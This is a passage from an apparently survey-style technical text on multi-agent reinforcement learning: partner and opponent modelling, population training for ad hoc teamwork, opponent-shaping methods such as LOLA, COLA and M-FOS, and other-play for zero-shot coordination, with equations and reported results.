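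The researchers chose all these statistics by hand. Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, instead trained an observer called ToMnet to extract what it needed from raw behaviour. ToMnet has three networks:

- The character net receives the agent's behaviour in past episodes. It turns each episode into a vector and adds the vectors together, which gives a summary of the agent's lasting traits.
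- The mental state net receives the character summary and the current episode so far. It produces a second vector, which describes the agent's present state of mind.
- The prediction net receives both vectors and the current state of the grid. It predicts the agent's next action, the objects it will pick up and the places it will visit.

The observer trains on many agents and learns to predict each one's behaviour from a little evidence. Its weights store what those agents have in common and so act as a prior, while the vectors it computes for a new agent act as a posterior.

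An experiment with agents that move at random shows how much an observer's predictions depend on this prior. Each agent has fixed probabilities for five actions, drawn from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter α. When α is small, nearly every agent repeats a single action, and when α is large, most agents vary their actions. After an observer has seen an agent act once, the correct probability that the agent will repeat that action is (1 + α)/(1 + 5α), which is 96% for α = 0.01 and 25% for α = 3. ToMnet came close to the correct answers for the population it had trained on, but predicted agents from other populations less well. An observer that has only seen agents with α = 0.01 will put the probability of a repeat at 96% after one observation, even for an agent from the α = 3 population.

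Rabinowitz and colleagues then trained ToMnet on 120 reinforcement-learning agents, some blind and some without memory, and tested it on 120 new agents of the same kinds. In one test, they moved an agent's target object while the agent couldn't see it. ToMnet, which received the whole grid as input, predicted that the agent would still head for the old location. It made similar predictions even when its training had included no such moves. It had learned that agents act on what they have seen, without being programmed to treat them as having beliefs.

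ToMnet only observes other agents. *ToMCAT* (2025) uses a similar network to model the teammates of agents that must also act. Such agents rarely see everything their partners do. Albrecht and Stone found relatively little work on learning models of behaviour from incomplete observations, and most of it was on games such as poker.

Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht addressed this gap with LIAM in *Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020). During training, LIAM's encoder receives only the agent's own observations and actions, and a decoder learns to reconstruct the other agent's observations and actions from the encoder's output. The decoder is needed only in training, so the agent can play without access to that information. Its policy still receives the encoder's output, which contains a guess about it.

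One episode shows the guess changing. The agent has to reach the landmark that matches its own colour, which its partner can see but it can't. It sends messages and watches how its partner reacts. At the start, the reconstruction gives all the colours similar values. By step 7, blue has the highest value, and the agent sets off towards the blue landmark. After the tenth exchange, red, the correct colour, has the highest value, and the agent turns round.

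### What to predict, and when it pays

These systems predict different things, and Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the best choice depends on the task. In rock-paper-scissors, a player needs the opponent's next move. In chess, the position several moves ahead matters more. Their system, MIX, trains four encoders on the agent's own observations and actions. They predict the opponent's next action, the opponent's current observation, a future state of the game and the agent's own future reward. A gating network combines the results:

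z = Σₖ wₖ ⊙ eₖ

Here eₖ is the output of encoder k, wₖ holds a weight for each feature of eₖ, and ⊙ means multiplying feature by feature. The gate is trained together with the policy, so it gives more weight to features that help the agent earn reward.

Although this encoder predicts the agent's own reward, a simple classifier could identify the opponent from its output far more often than chance, because the reward the agent can expect depends on its opponent.

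Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues compared MIX with LIAM and other methods in a simplified poker game, a predator–prey game, a foraging game and a football scenario with six opponents. MIX matched or beat the others in most settings, while each encoder used alone did poorly in at least one game. Another method, which predicts future states, did well at foraging but scored below an agent with no opponent model in one predator–prey setting. In the three games with separate test opponents, performance generally fell against opponents absent from training.

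Petran and Edelkamp (2027), in *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?*, looked more closely at where the benefit comes from. In their game, two players compete for food on a grid, and fog hides everything beyond a short distance. Their agent predicts where the opponent is heading and adds the prediction to its own view as a heatmap. They compared this agent with one that lacked the heatmap, then blanked out the trained agent's heatmap to see how much the agent relied on it.

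The table shows how many more pieces of food the agent with the opponent model collected than the agent without it, on a map with seven pieces. It covers the settings where both agents trained reliably. Two equal players would collect 3.5 pieces each.

| Opponent | Fog | With heatmap | Heatmap blanked out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-food player, met in training | Thick | +0.64 | −0.47 |
| Nearest-food player, met in training | Thin | +0.41 | −0.07 |
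| Random-food player, new to the policy | Thick | +0.31 | −0.37 |
| Random-food player, new to the policy | Thin | +0.52 | +0.28 |
| Player that shadows the agent | Thick | +0.12 | −0.26 |
| Player that shadows the agent | Thin | +0.02 | −0.10 |

The model helped against opponents that were looking for food, because their goals gave the agent new information about the map. It helped much less against an opponent that went wherever the agent was going, because the agent already knew its own plans. On a map with closely packed food, the advantage mostly disappeared once both agents were well trained, because losing one piece of food matters little when another is nearby.

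Petran and Edelkamp also found a benefit that had little to do with prediction during play. With a less stable training method, the ordinary agent often learned badly, and the agent with the opponent model led by as much as 1.50 pieces. Over half of that lead, 0.84, remained after they blanked out the heatmap. A higher score in such a setting therefore doesn't show that an agent is using predictions about its opponent.

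The experiments used only three training runs per setting, and some differences are no larger than the variation between runs. The random-food player was new to the policy but had appeared in the data used to prepare the opponent model. The heatmap also summarises past observations that the ordinary agent never received, so some of its benefit may come from memory.

### Fictitious co-play

An agent can also learn to adapt without an explicit model of its partner, if its training partners are varied enough. Given M training partners, the designers look for the policy with the highest average return,

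π* = argmax_π (1/M) Σⱼ J(π, πⱼ)

which is the best response to the whole population. The result depends mostly on who is in that population.

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, proposed a simple way to choose training partners, called fictitious co-play. They used a version of Overcooked in which two cooks put three tomatoes in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it. Both cooks receive the same reward for each delivery. The game has five kitchens, one of which is a ring where the cooks must agree on which direction to move.

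The researchers first trained 32 agents separately by self-play, changing only the random seed. The agents could settle on different conventions, such as walking clockwise or anticlockwise. The researchers kept three copies of each agent: the untrained network, a copy from partway through training that earned about half the final reward, and the finished agent. They then froze all 96 copies and trained a new agent with them, drawing a partner at random for each episode.

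Freezing the partners forces the new agent to adapt to them. If all the agents keep learning together, they tend to converge on the same way of playing, and the variety among partners disappears.

The training partners include half-trained and untrained copies because people differ in skill as well as in habits. A fully trained self-play agent always does its share of the work promptly, so an agent trained only with such partners doesn't learn what to do when someone blocks the doorway or forgets the soup.

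Training with these weaker partners greatly improved the agents' performance. Strouse and colleagues tested the agents with a human proxy, a model trained to imitate recorded human play. Agents trained with the full method delivered 10.6 soups per episode, while those trained only with the 32 finished agents delivered 4.7. With an untrained partner, the figures were 8.6 and 1.0. The larger number of partners doesn't explain the difference, because agents trained with partners from only four self-play runs, twelve partners including the weaker copies, still delivered 8.4 soups with the human proxy. Increasing the number of runs from 32 to 128 made almost no difference.

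The researchers then recruited 114 people online, who each played 20 one-minute episodes with a changing sequence of agents. Teams with the fictitious co-play agent delivered significantly more soups on average than teams with agents trained by self-play, in a population that learned together, or with a model cloned from human play. Participants also preferred it to every alternative, though the preference over the agent trained with the cloned model was only narrowly significant (p = 0.047). The researchers had built that model from half of the five games recorded per kitchen, so more human data might have produced a stronger agent.

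People may have liked the fictitious co-play agent because of how it moved. In most kitchens it moved more often than the other agents, which suggests fewer collisions. It also used both cooking pots about equally, as people do, while the other agents strongly preferred one. One participant complained that some partners "seemed to get 'stuck' until I moved out of their way".

### Making partners differ on purpose

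Changing the random seed produces variety only by chance. Hammond, Craggs and colleagues (2024), in *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork*, describe a family of methods that pursue it directly, by training partners to score well with their own copies and badly with each other. In a simple version, the nth partner maximizes

J(πₙ, πₙ) − (λ/(n − 1)) Σⱼ J(πₙ, πⱼ)

where the sum runs over the partners already in the population and λ sets how much difference matters. Take the game with ten levers, with λ = 0.5 and one existing partner that always pulls lever 1. A new partner that also pulls lever 1 scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, while one that pulls any other lever scores 1. If the designers repeat this ten times, they get one partner for each lever.

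An agent can exploit this objective when a game lasts longer than one move. It might pull lever 3 first as a handshake and, if its partner pulls any other lever, refuse to match that partner for the rest of the game. It scores well with its own copy, and badly with other partners only because it sabotages them. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) describes a method called CoMeDi, which adds a term to the objective to discourage such sabotage. The paper's own method learns a generative model of partners and samples new ones from it.

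Hammond and colleagues found a cheaper source of variety in the symmetries of the task. A symmetry φ relabels states, observations and actions without changing the task, as when every red card in Hanabi becomes blue and every blue card red. If a partner uses red hints to mean "play this card", the relabelled partner uses blue ones. The agent then maximizes its return averaged over both partners and relabellings:

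π* = argmax_π E_{j,φ} [J(φ(π), πⱼ)]

The formula relabels the agent instead of the partner, which has the same effect from the agent's side and means the designers don't need access to the partner's inputs. At each step, φ translates what the agent sees, the agent chooses an action, and the inverse of φ translates the action back. Hanabi's five colours can be rearranged in 120 ways, so each partner can appear in up to 120 versions.

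They first tested this on two rounds of the ten-lever game, where players see each other's first choice before the second round. Each of the five training partners had its own lever and always pulled it. An ordinary best response learned to guess one of those five levers and then copy its partner's choice, which scored 0.2 + 1 = 1.2 in training. With test partners spread over all ten levers, it scored 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6, because it had never learned to copy partners who pulled the other five. The agent trained with relabelling scored 0.1 + 1 = 1.1 with both sets of partners.

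In Hanabi, the researchers trained agents with six partners from a population of thirteen and tested them with the other seven. Relabelling raised the average score from 13.1 to 15.4 out of 25. The agents also gave fewer colour hints and relied more on other hints, such as rank, because they could no longer tell how a partner would interpret a colour.

When Hammond and colleagues paired these cautious agents with partners trained to avoid arbitrary conventions, relabelling significantly lowered the score. Those partners rely on explicit information about colour for about 65% of the cards they play, and the agents had learned not to give it.

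Relabelling requires the designers to know the symmetries, and it changes a partner's convention without changing how well it plays. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, instead create partners that have to take a detour. They pick one or more states s̃ from earlier play and penalise a partner for going near them:

R̃ = R − α Σ 1/(‖s′ − s̃‖ + ε)

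Here R is the ordinary reward, s′ is the next state, α sets the size of the penalty and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. A partner that must keep away from one corridor finds another route that works but may be slower. The main agent trains on the original task, half the time with copies of itself and half with these partners, without being told which states they are avoiding.

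Some states are essential, such as the place where the plates are kept, and a partner that avoided them could hardly cook. The method therefore estimates how much the return would fall if each state were blocked, and gradually stops choosing to block the states that would reduce it most.

Kang and colleagues tested this in a game where four agents start together and must each go to a different one of four destinations, which they can do in 24 ways. Ordinary self-play scored 990 with training partners but 77 in cross-play, where fictitious co-play scored 236 and state blocking scored 957. In the ring-shaped Overcooked kitchen, the three methods scored 41, 166 and 316 in cross-play, respectively.

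Because these cross-play partners come from the same method, a high score can reflect how similar the agents are as well as how well they adapt. Kang and colleagues also report that their method did best with partners trained by other methods. In a study with 40 people, their agent scored highest in all five kitchens and had the fewest collisions per delivery. They tuned their method's settings for each environment, which may account for some of its lead.

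### How far coverage can reach

The main objection to all these methods is that an agent can recognise only what its training has prepared it for. With 32 random seeds, the chance of missing any particular one of ten equally likely levers is about 3%, but the same number of seeds could cover at most 32 of the 120 colour arrangements in Hanabi. Strouse and colleagues acknowledge that more complex games might need an unrealistically large population.

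Adding variety can also make an agent worse if the added partners are unlike anyone it will meet. Suppose a cautious opening scores 0.6 with everyone, while convention A scores 1 with partners who use it and 0 with the rest. If 80% of real partners use A, the agent should follow it and average 0.8. But if the designers add so many other conventions that only 30% of the training partners use A, the agent will learn the cautious opening and score 0.6. The loss of colour hints in Hanabi was a real example.

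Defenders of population training reply that the population, even if it doesn't include the eventual partner, only has to be varied enough for the agent to learn to watch its partner and adjust. The relabelled lever agent, for example, learned to pull whatever its partner had pulled, which works for any lever. Partners can also be useful without being realistic. An untrained network that moves at random is a poor imitation of a person, yet removing the untrained and half-trained copies cut the score with the human proxy by more than half. Human data doesn't guarantee coverage either. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) found that models cloned from human play in Overcooked failed to reproduce the full range of human behaviour.

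The reply is convincing for Overcooked, where people and agents can see each other's movements and a good player can work around a bad one. It is weaker for Hanabi, where an agent that misreads a hint may lose a life before it has seen enough to correct itself. Even when Hammond and colleagues trained an agent with relabelled versions of eleven of the thirteen partners, it averaged only 16.3 points with the remaining two, compared with about 24 for self-play agents playing with their own training partners.

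### Weak partners, unfamiliar conventions and the first move

None of these methods has to assume that the partner is competent, but designers must include weak partners if they want the agent to cope with them. Fictitious co-play includes them most directly. Relabelling leaves skill unchanged, so it adds no weak partners to a population of experts. State blocking adds partners that take worse routes, but it is designed not to make them helpless.

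The methods also allow the partner's convention to differ from the agent's own, but they assume that it is close enough to something in training for the agent to recognise it, and that the agent has time to do so. On the first pull in the ten-lever game, the agent has not yet seen its partner act, so it can only guess, even if it was trained with every kind of partner.

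## Assuming the other agent is still learning

An agent can recognise a partner from its past behaviour only if the partner keeps behaving that way, and a partner that is still learning doesn't. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, call this problem policy drift, because the agent's records of play come from policies that the partner has since changed. But the partner learns from games that the agent also plays in, so the agent can influence what the partner learns. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) defines shaping as manipulating another player's learning and thereby its later behaviour.

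Most of this research uses games in which the players' interests partly conflict. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each receives −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives 0 and the other player −3. In a single round, a player always does one point better by defecting, whatever the other player does. When the game repeats, a player can make its cooperation depend on what the other player did before. The best-known strategy of this kind is tit-for-tat, in which a player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move.

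### Looking one update ahead

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced the method known as LOLA. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the parameters of the two agents' policies. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each agent has five: one sets its probability of cooperating in the first round, and the others set it after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Let V₁(θ₁, θ₂) and V₂(θ₁, θ₂) be the agents' expected returns. A naive learner treats the other agent's policy as fixed and takes a step of size δ in the direction that raises its own return fastest:

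θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ ∇₁V₁(θ₁, θ₂)

Here ∇₁ means the gradient with respect to θ₁. A LOLA agent instead maximizes the return it would receive after the other agent's next update, V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂). It assumes that the other agent is a naive learner with step size η:

Δθ₂ = η ∇₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂)

For a small update, a first-order expansion gives

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) ≈ V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + (Δθ₂)ᵀ ∇₂V₁(θ₁, θ₂)

The last step is to differentiate this with respect to θ₁. Both factors in the second term depend on θ₁, but Foerster and colleagues keep only the part that comes from Δθ₂, because that is the part the agent uses to influence the other's learning. The update becomes

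θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ ∇₁V₁ + δη (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂

The term δ ∇₁V₁ is the naive step. In the added term, ∇₂V₁ measures how much the first agent would gain from a change in the other's policy, and ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how a change in the first agent's policy would alter the other's next step. Their product therefore pushes the first agent towards policy changes that steer the other agent's learning to the first agent's benefit.

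A simplified case shows how this produces reciprocity. Suppose the first agent cooperates with probability p after the other cooperates and q after it defects, while the other agent's choices don't depend on the first agent's moves. If the other agent cooperates once instead of defecting, it loses 1 point in that round. The probability that the first agent cooperates in the next round rises by p − q, and that cooperation is worth 2 points to the other agent. With a discount factor of 0.96, cooperating increases the other agent's discounted return if 2 × 0.96 × (p − q) > 1, which means p − q must be more than about 0.52.

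A naive learner in the first agent's position has no incentive to create that gap, because it treats the other's policy as fixed. Under that assumption, cooperating only lowers its own score, so it reduces both p and q. The added term in LOLA raises p and lowers q, because a wider gap makes the other agent's next update more favourable to cooperation.

### What the agent has to know

To compute the added term, a LOLA agent needs the other agent's parameters, its return function V₂, its learning rule and its step size. In small repeated games, Foerster and colleagues calculate the gradients exactly. In larger games, they estimate them from batches of episodes, using both agents' rewards. If the other agent's parameters are hidden, the LOLA agent fits a model to its recent actions by choosing the parameters that make those actions most likely:

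θ̂₂ = argmax_θ Σₜ log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ)

If the opponent is a neural network, an agent can't recover its true parameters from its behaviour, because many different sets of weights produce the same behaviour. The resulting errors affect the estimated gradients. Foerster and colleagues measured the effect in the Coin Game, which differs from the game of that name used to test Self Other-Modeling. A red and a blue agent each gain 1 point for any coin they pick up, but when one takes a coin of the other's colour, the other loses 2. Naive learners took coins regardless of colour. LOLA agents with access to each other's parameters took their own colour about 80% of the time, and those that had to estimate the parameters did so about 60% of the time.

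### Results in two repeated games

Foerster and colleagues trained 50 pairs of each kind of agent in the prisoner's dilemma and in matching pennies. In matching pennies, one player wins a point if the coins match and the other wins if they differ, so the only equilibrium is for both to choose heads half the time.

| Both agents | Tit-for-tat in prisoner's dilemma | Mean reward per round in prisoner's dilemma | Equilibrium play in matching pennies |
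|---|---|---|---|
| Naive, exact gradients | 20.8% | −1.98 | 0.0% |
| LOLA, exact gradients | 81.0% | −1.06 | 98.8% |
| Naive, estimated gradients | 20.0% | −1.98 | 13.2% |
| LOLA, estimated gradients | 66.4% | −1.17 | 93.2% |

In the prisoner's dilemma, naive learners ended up with rewards close to −2, the result of constant defection, while LOLA agents ended up close to −1, the result of constant cooperation. In matching pennies, both kinds of pair averaged zero because the game is zero-sum. Rewards varied more between naive learners, with a standard deviation of 0.37 compared with 0.02 for LOLA (using exact gradients), because each learner kept adopting nearly predictable strategies that its opponent could exploit.

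A LOLA agent also outscored a naive learner in the prisoner's dilemma, by −1.28 to −1.54. Two LOLA agents playing each other did better still, at −1.04 each. Foerster and colleagues then built a second-order agent that expects its opponent to use LOLA. Against a LOLA agent it scored −1.17, less than the −1.04 another LOLA agent would have scored, so they found no incentive to switch from LOLA to the second-order method.

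### When both agents try to lead

A LOLA agent assumes that the other agent is a naive learner, which is false when both are LOLA agents. Each expects to influence the other's learning but does not account for the other trying to influence its own. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) describes such agents as "arrogant" and shows that they can move away from outcomes where naive learners would have settled.

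The Tandem game shows what goes wrong. One agent chooses a number x and the other chooses y. Their payoffs are

V₁ = 2x − (x + y)² and V₂ = 2y − (x + y)²

Each agent gains from raising its own number, but a high total lowers both payoffs. Naive learners stop when x + y = 1, where an equal split gives each of them 0. Suppose the first agent uses LOLA with η = 0.1. It calculates that raising x will make the other agent lower y, which helps the first agent. Against a naive learner, y keeps falling, while x and the LOLA agent's payoff keep rising. If both agents use LOLA, both raise their numbers. Each agent's update is proportional to 2 − 2(x + y) + 0.4(x + y), so they stop only when the total reaches 1.25. With an equal split, each then receives −0.31.

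One possible repair is to give each agent a more accurate model of the other. A second-order agent assumes that the other uses LOLA, a third-order agent assumes that the other is second-order, and so on. If the predicted updates converge, then in the limit each agent predicts the other correctly. Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022) prove in *COLA* that these updates don't always converge. In the Tandem game with a step size of 1, the predicted step roughly doubles with each order.

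Their own method, COLA, skips the sequence and looks directly for two update rules, f₁ and f₂, that are correct about each other:

f₁(θ₁, θ₂) = α ∇₁[V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + f₂(θ₁, θ₂))]

f₂(θ₁, θ₂) = α ∇₂[V₂(θ₁ + f₁(θ₁, θ₂), θ₂)]

Here α is both each agent's own step size and the step size it expects the other to use. Two neural networks represent the rules, and training reduces the difference between the two sides of each equation over many randomly chosen pairs of parameters. The agents then use the finished rules to learn the game.

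COLA converged at larger step sizes than LOLA in several games. In a game where one player proposes how to split $10 and the other can reject the offer, it was the only method tested that consistently reached the fair split at a high step size. In the prisoner's dilemma at a high step size, it learned a noisy version of tit-for-tat with a nearly optimal total payoff, although the equations held only approximately. At low step sizes in that game, every method learned to defect.

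Willi and colleagues prove that LOLA's arrogance can persist even when each agent models the other accurately. Researchers had suspected that it came from LOLA's false model of the other agent. For the Tandem game with α = 0.1, one solution of the equations is a pair of rules under which the agents stop at a total of about 1.17. With an equal split, each agent receives −0.20, which is better than the result for two LOLA agents but worse than the result for two naive learners. Each agent predicts the other's update correctly but still gains by pushing the other to give way.

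COLA also needs access to the other agent's parameters and payoffs. It replaces the assumption that the other agent is a naive learner with another specific assumption, that the other agent learns by the matching rule.

### Learning to shape over many episodes

An agent can instead learn by trial and error how its behaviour affects another learner. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) treats a whole episode of the original game as one step in a larger game. The shaping agent, M-FOS, chooses a policy for the episode and receives the episode's return as its reward. The other agent then updates its policy using its own learning rule, and the next episode begins. M-FOS doesn't need a formula for those updates and can be trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. Because it maximizes the total return over 100 such episodes, it can accept a loss now for a gain many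 updates later.

In the prisoner's dilemma, M-FOS scored −0.51 against a naive learner, which scored −2.14. M-FOS played tit-for-tat until the naive learner cooperated, then alternated between exploiting it and defecting outright. The naive learner would have done better by always defecting, which guarantees at least −2, but it adjusted too gradually to find the best response.

M-FOS also exploited LOLA, scoring −0.73 to LOLA's −2.09, which Foerster and colleagues had failed to do with a second-order method. Lu and colleagues got this result by training M-FOS with a genetic algorithm. When they used reinforcement learning instead, both agents scored about −1.02, so LOLA's weakness isn't easy to find. Two M-FOS agents cooperated after a training schedule that gradually replaced naive partners with other M-FOS agents.

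M-FOS doesn't need the other agent's learning rule, but in these small games it does observe the other agent's policy. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that needs neither. It has a single policy with a memory that spans many episodes, so it can infer from the other agent's behaviour how that agent is changing. The paper also corrects how training assigns credit. A learner usually updates from a batch of parallel games, so one action in one game has only a small effect on the update, but the update affects every game that follows. The paper's method credits the action with its effect across the whole batch.

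### Shaping agents that adapt within an episode

A trained agent whose weights are fixed may still adapt to its partner by responding to what has happened so far in the episode. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, asked whether this kind of adaptation is enough to produce cooperation without a special shaping method. Each agent played half its games of 100-round prisoner's dilemma against another learning agent and half against a simple fixed policy with randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating. The agents had to infer from the moves which kind of opponent they faced.

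The agents learned to cooperate with each other. If they received the opponent's identity at the start, or trained only with another learning agent, they learned to defect. Weis and colleagues explain the difference with three further experiments. An agent trained only against the fixed policies learned to find the best response to each one during a game. They froze this agent and trained a second one against it. The second agent learned to extort the first, steering it into cooperating while taking the larger share of the reward. When two extorting agents trained together, each pushed the other towards cooperation, and both became more cooperative.

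This sequence supports their explanation, because each experiment produces the behaviour the next one needs. The test without fixed opponents is less clear, since it also removed the agents' initial training on games between fixed policies.

In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead trained a network called DUOS to produce the learning rule itself. After each match, the network takes the agent's policy, the agent's payoffs and both players' moves as input, then updates the agent's policy. It is never given the other agent's policy, rewards or learning rule.

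DUOS played 50 matches of 20 rounds against a naive learner in the prisoner's dilemma. Both began by cooperating about half the time, but by the end the naive learner cooperated in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in 16.4%. When Lee and colleagues replayed the matches with DUOS using its final policy from the start, the naive learner cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds, so DUOS had obtained cooperation by changing its policy over time. With a copy of itself, DUOS reached 99.8% cooperation, and agents from separate training runs followed a similar course.

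DUOS had the best average score in a tournament of five games, but it came fifth in one of them and third in the Coin Game, where its rule was almost the same as ordinary reinforcement learning. The prisoner's dilemma also makes it fairly easy for separately trained agents to cooperate, because mutual cooperation is the one outcome that both can aim for, so they don't have to choose between equivalent options as they would with ten equal levers.

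Stag Hunt comes closer to that choice. Both players do best if they hunt stag together, but a player who hunts hare is safe whatever the other does. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, trained pairs of small language models on this game. When both were naive learners, 90% of runs settled on hare and the average reward was 1.30. They then gave one model a running count of past outcomes and updated that model only after its partner had learned from five episodes. All the runs settled on stag, and both models earned about 3.96. In a separate test, the running count alone was not enough to shape the partner's learning effectively. The same method let a model exploit its partner in the prisoner's dilemma, where it earned 3.96 and its partner earned 0.10.

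### A learner without a settled convention

LOLA assumes that the other agent can improve its return in small steps, but not that it already plays well. If the other agent's policy is fixed, LOLA predicts changes that never happen. Methods that learn over many episodes assume that the other agent learns somewhat like the agents used in training. They often benefit from the other agent's weaknesses, as M-FOS did when the naive learner adjusted too slowly.

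These methods all try to move the partner to a convention that suits the shaping agent, without assuming that the two already share one. In the repeated lever game, an agent could keep pulling lever 3 until its partner learned that no other lever scored points. But if the partner did the same with lever 7, both would score 0 for as long as neither switched.

Lu and colleagues found a severe case of this in Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. A driver who goes straight wins 1 point if the other swerves, but both lose 100 if they crash. LOLA scored 0.94 against a naive learner, which learned to swerve, and −85.96 against another LOLA agent. But Willi and colleagues found that LOLA agents swerved at high step sizes if they used the exact gradient instead of the first-order expansion.

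Shaping also takes time, because the partner needs a chance to learn between games or at least to adapt during a long one. Neither can happen in a single pull of the lever game.

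## Assuming a partner who reasons alike but shares no labels

Two agents that meet only once have no time to shape each other's learning, so anything that helps them coordinate has to come from their training. Hu and colleagues therefore ask what learning rule several designers should agree on if each will build an agent for cooperative tasks they don't know in advance, and they can't consult each other after agreeing on the rule.

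The designers can agree on a general method, but not on names for the actions in a task that none of them has seen. "Always pull lever 3" doesn't help if one designer's lever 3 is another's lever 8. Hu and colleagues propose other-play, a training method in which an agent practises with a copy of itself that uses different names for the same things.

### The lever that pays less

In one variant of the ten-lever game, matching on any of nine levers pays 1 and matching on the tenth pays 0.9. Agents trained by successful self-play settle on one of the nine and never choose the tenth, so two agents from separate runs match with probability 1/9 and average about 0.11. Both agents can identify the 0.9 lever without shared labels because it is the only one with its payoff, and they score 0.9 if they both pull it.

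The 0.9 lever stands out like the single house on Schelling's map, but it does so because of its payoff, which is part of the task. Hu and colleagues describe zero-shot coordination as a special case of Schelling's problem in which the parties share no background.

### Relabelling a task

Other-play relies on the symmetries of a task. Formally, a symmetry φ maps each of the sets of states, actions and observations one-to-one onto itself and satisfies

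P(φ(s′) | φ(s), φ(a)) = P(s′ | s, a)

R(φ(s′), φ(a), φ(s)) = R(s′, a, s)

O(φ(o) | φ(s), φ(a), i) = O(o | s, a, i)

for all states, actions and observations. Here P is the probability of moving from state s to state s′ after the joint action a, R is the reward, and O is the probability that agent i observes o. Hu and colleagues give the example of a robot in a room with its goal in the middle. If someone flips the map from top to bottom and swaps the actions "up" and "down", the robot faces exactly the same task.

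Relabelling also turns one policy into another. The policy φ(π) takes action φ(a) after history φ(τ) exactly as often as π takes action a after history τ. Self-play looks for the pair of policies with the highest return J(π¹, π²). Other-play instead maximizes

J_OP(π) = E_φ[J(π¹, φ(π²))]

where φ is equally likely to be any symmetry in the set Φ of all the task's symmetries.

In the lever game, Φ contains the 9! = 362,880 ways of rearranging the nine equal levers, all of which leave the 0.9 lever in place. If a policy always pulls one of the nine, its relabelled partner is equally likely to pull any of them, so the objective is 1/9. If it always pulls the 0.9 lever, the partner does too, and the objective is 0.9. Mixing the two doesn't help, because an agent that pulls the 0.9 lever with probability p, and otherwise pulls one of the nine, gets 0.9p² + (1 − p)²/9, which is highest at p = 1.

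### The proof

The objective relabels only one of the two agents, but two separate designers might each have their own labels. Hu and colleagues prove that this makes no difference, using two facts. The first is that relabelling both agents in the same way leaves their return unchanged, because it only renames the task:

J(π¹, π²) = J(φ(π¹), φ(π²))

The second is that if you combine one fixed symmetry with every symmetry in Φ in turn, you get every symmetry in Φ exactly once. Shuffling the levers in one particular way and then in a random way is the same as shuffling them randomly. The proof then takes two steps:

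E_φ₂[J(π¹, φ₂(π²))] = E_φ₁,φ₂[J(φ₁(π¹), φ₁(φ₂(π²)))]

= E_φ₁,φ₂[J(φ₁(π¹), φ₂(π²))]

The first step applies a random φ₁ to both agents, which the first fact allows. The second step replaces the combination of φ₁ and a random φ₂ with φ₂ alone, because the combination is also a random symmetry. The last line is the return of two players who each choose a relabelling independently at random.

When two designers share no labels and use the same label-independent rule, the rule gives them no basis for choosing π over φ(π), so every relabelled version of a policy is equally likely. The other-play objective therefore measures the score they can expect when their agents play together. Hu and colleagues conclude that if one designer uses other-play, the other can do no better than to use it too, and that no other shared rule would give them a higher return. Treutlein and colleagues point out that this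 argument tacitly assumes that only one policy maximizes the objective. If several policies tie, the two designers can still end up with incompatible ones.

### Training with a private set of labels

Other-play draws a random symmetry for each agent at the start of every training episode and uses it to translate that agent's observations and actions. The rest of the training is ordinary self-play, so designers can add other-play to almost any existing algorithm.

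In Hanabi, Hu and colleagues train agents with the five colours randomly relabelled for the partner in each episode, drawing from all 120 rearrangements. Suppose an agent starts giving a red hint to mean "play your newest card" and a blue hint to mean "discard your oldest". Over many episodes, both hints appear to its partner as each of the five colours equally often, so the partner can't tell the two messages apart and the convention doesn't improve the score. The ranks keep their labels because relabelling them would change the game, since a colour's 1 must be played before its 2. Agents can therefore still attach special meanings to ranks.

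Other-play also allows agents to form a convention during an episode. Muglich, Forkel and colleagues (2025), in *Expected Return Symmetries*, describe a game in which two agents pull one of three equal levers, see each other's choice and then pull again. The best they can do in the first round is choose at random, which gives them a one in three chance of matching. Their choices give the levers different histories, which lets them coordinate in the second round. If they matched, both repeat their choice. Otherwise, both switch to the one lever that neither has pulled. With one point for each match, they average 1/3 + 1 = 4/3 points.

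Agents have no shared basis for choosing the same option if nothing they observe sets the options apart. Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* with a game in which two agents must pick the same card out of five. Each agent sees the cards in its own random arrangement and colours. Agents trained with other-play did no better than chance, even with their own training partners.

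Benintendi and colleagues then let each agent see which cards its partner's network was attending to, and trained the agents to attend to the same objects. Agents from separate runs now chose the same card 82% of the time. Without this information, their agreement fell back to chance.

### When a partner uses another method

An other-play agent scores 0 with a self-play agent in the lever game, because one pulls the 0.9 lever and the other pulls one of the nine. Whether it should pull the 0.9 lever therefore depends on how many partners do the same. Let q be the fraction of partners that use other-play, and suppose the rest use self-play. The 0.9 lever earns 0.9q on average, and any of the others earns (1 − q)/9. The 0.9 lever is better if

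0.9q > (1 − q)/9

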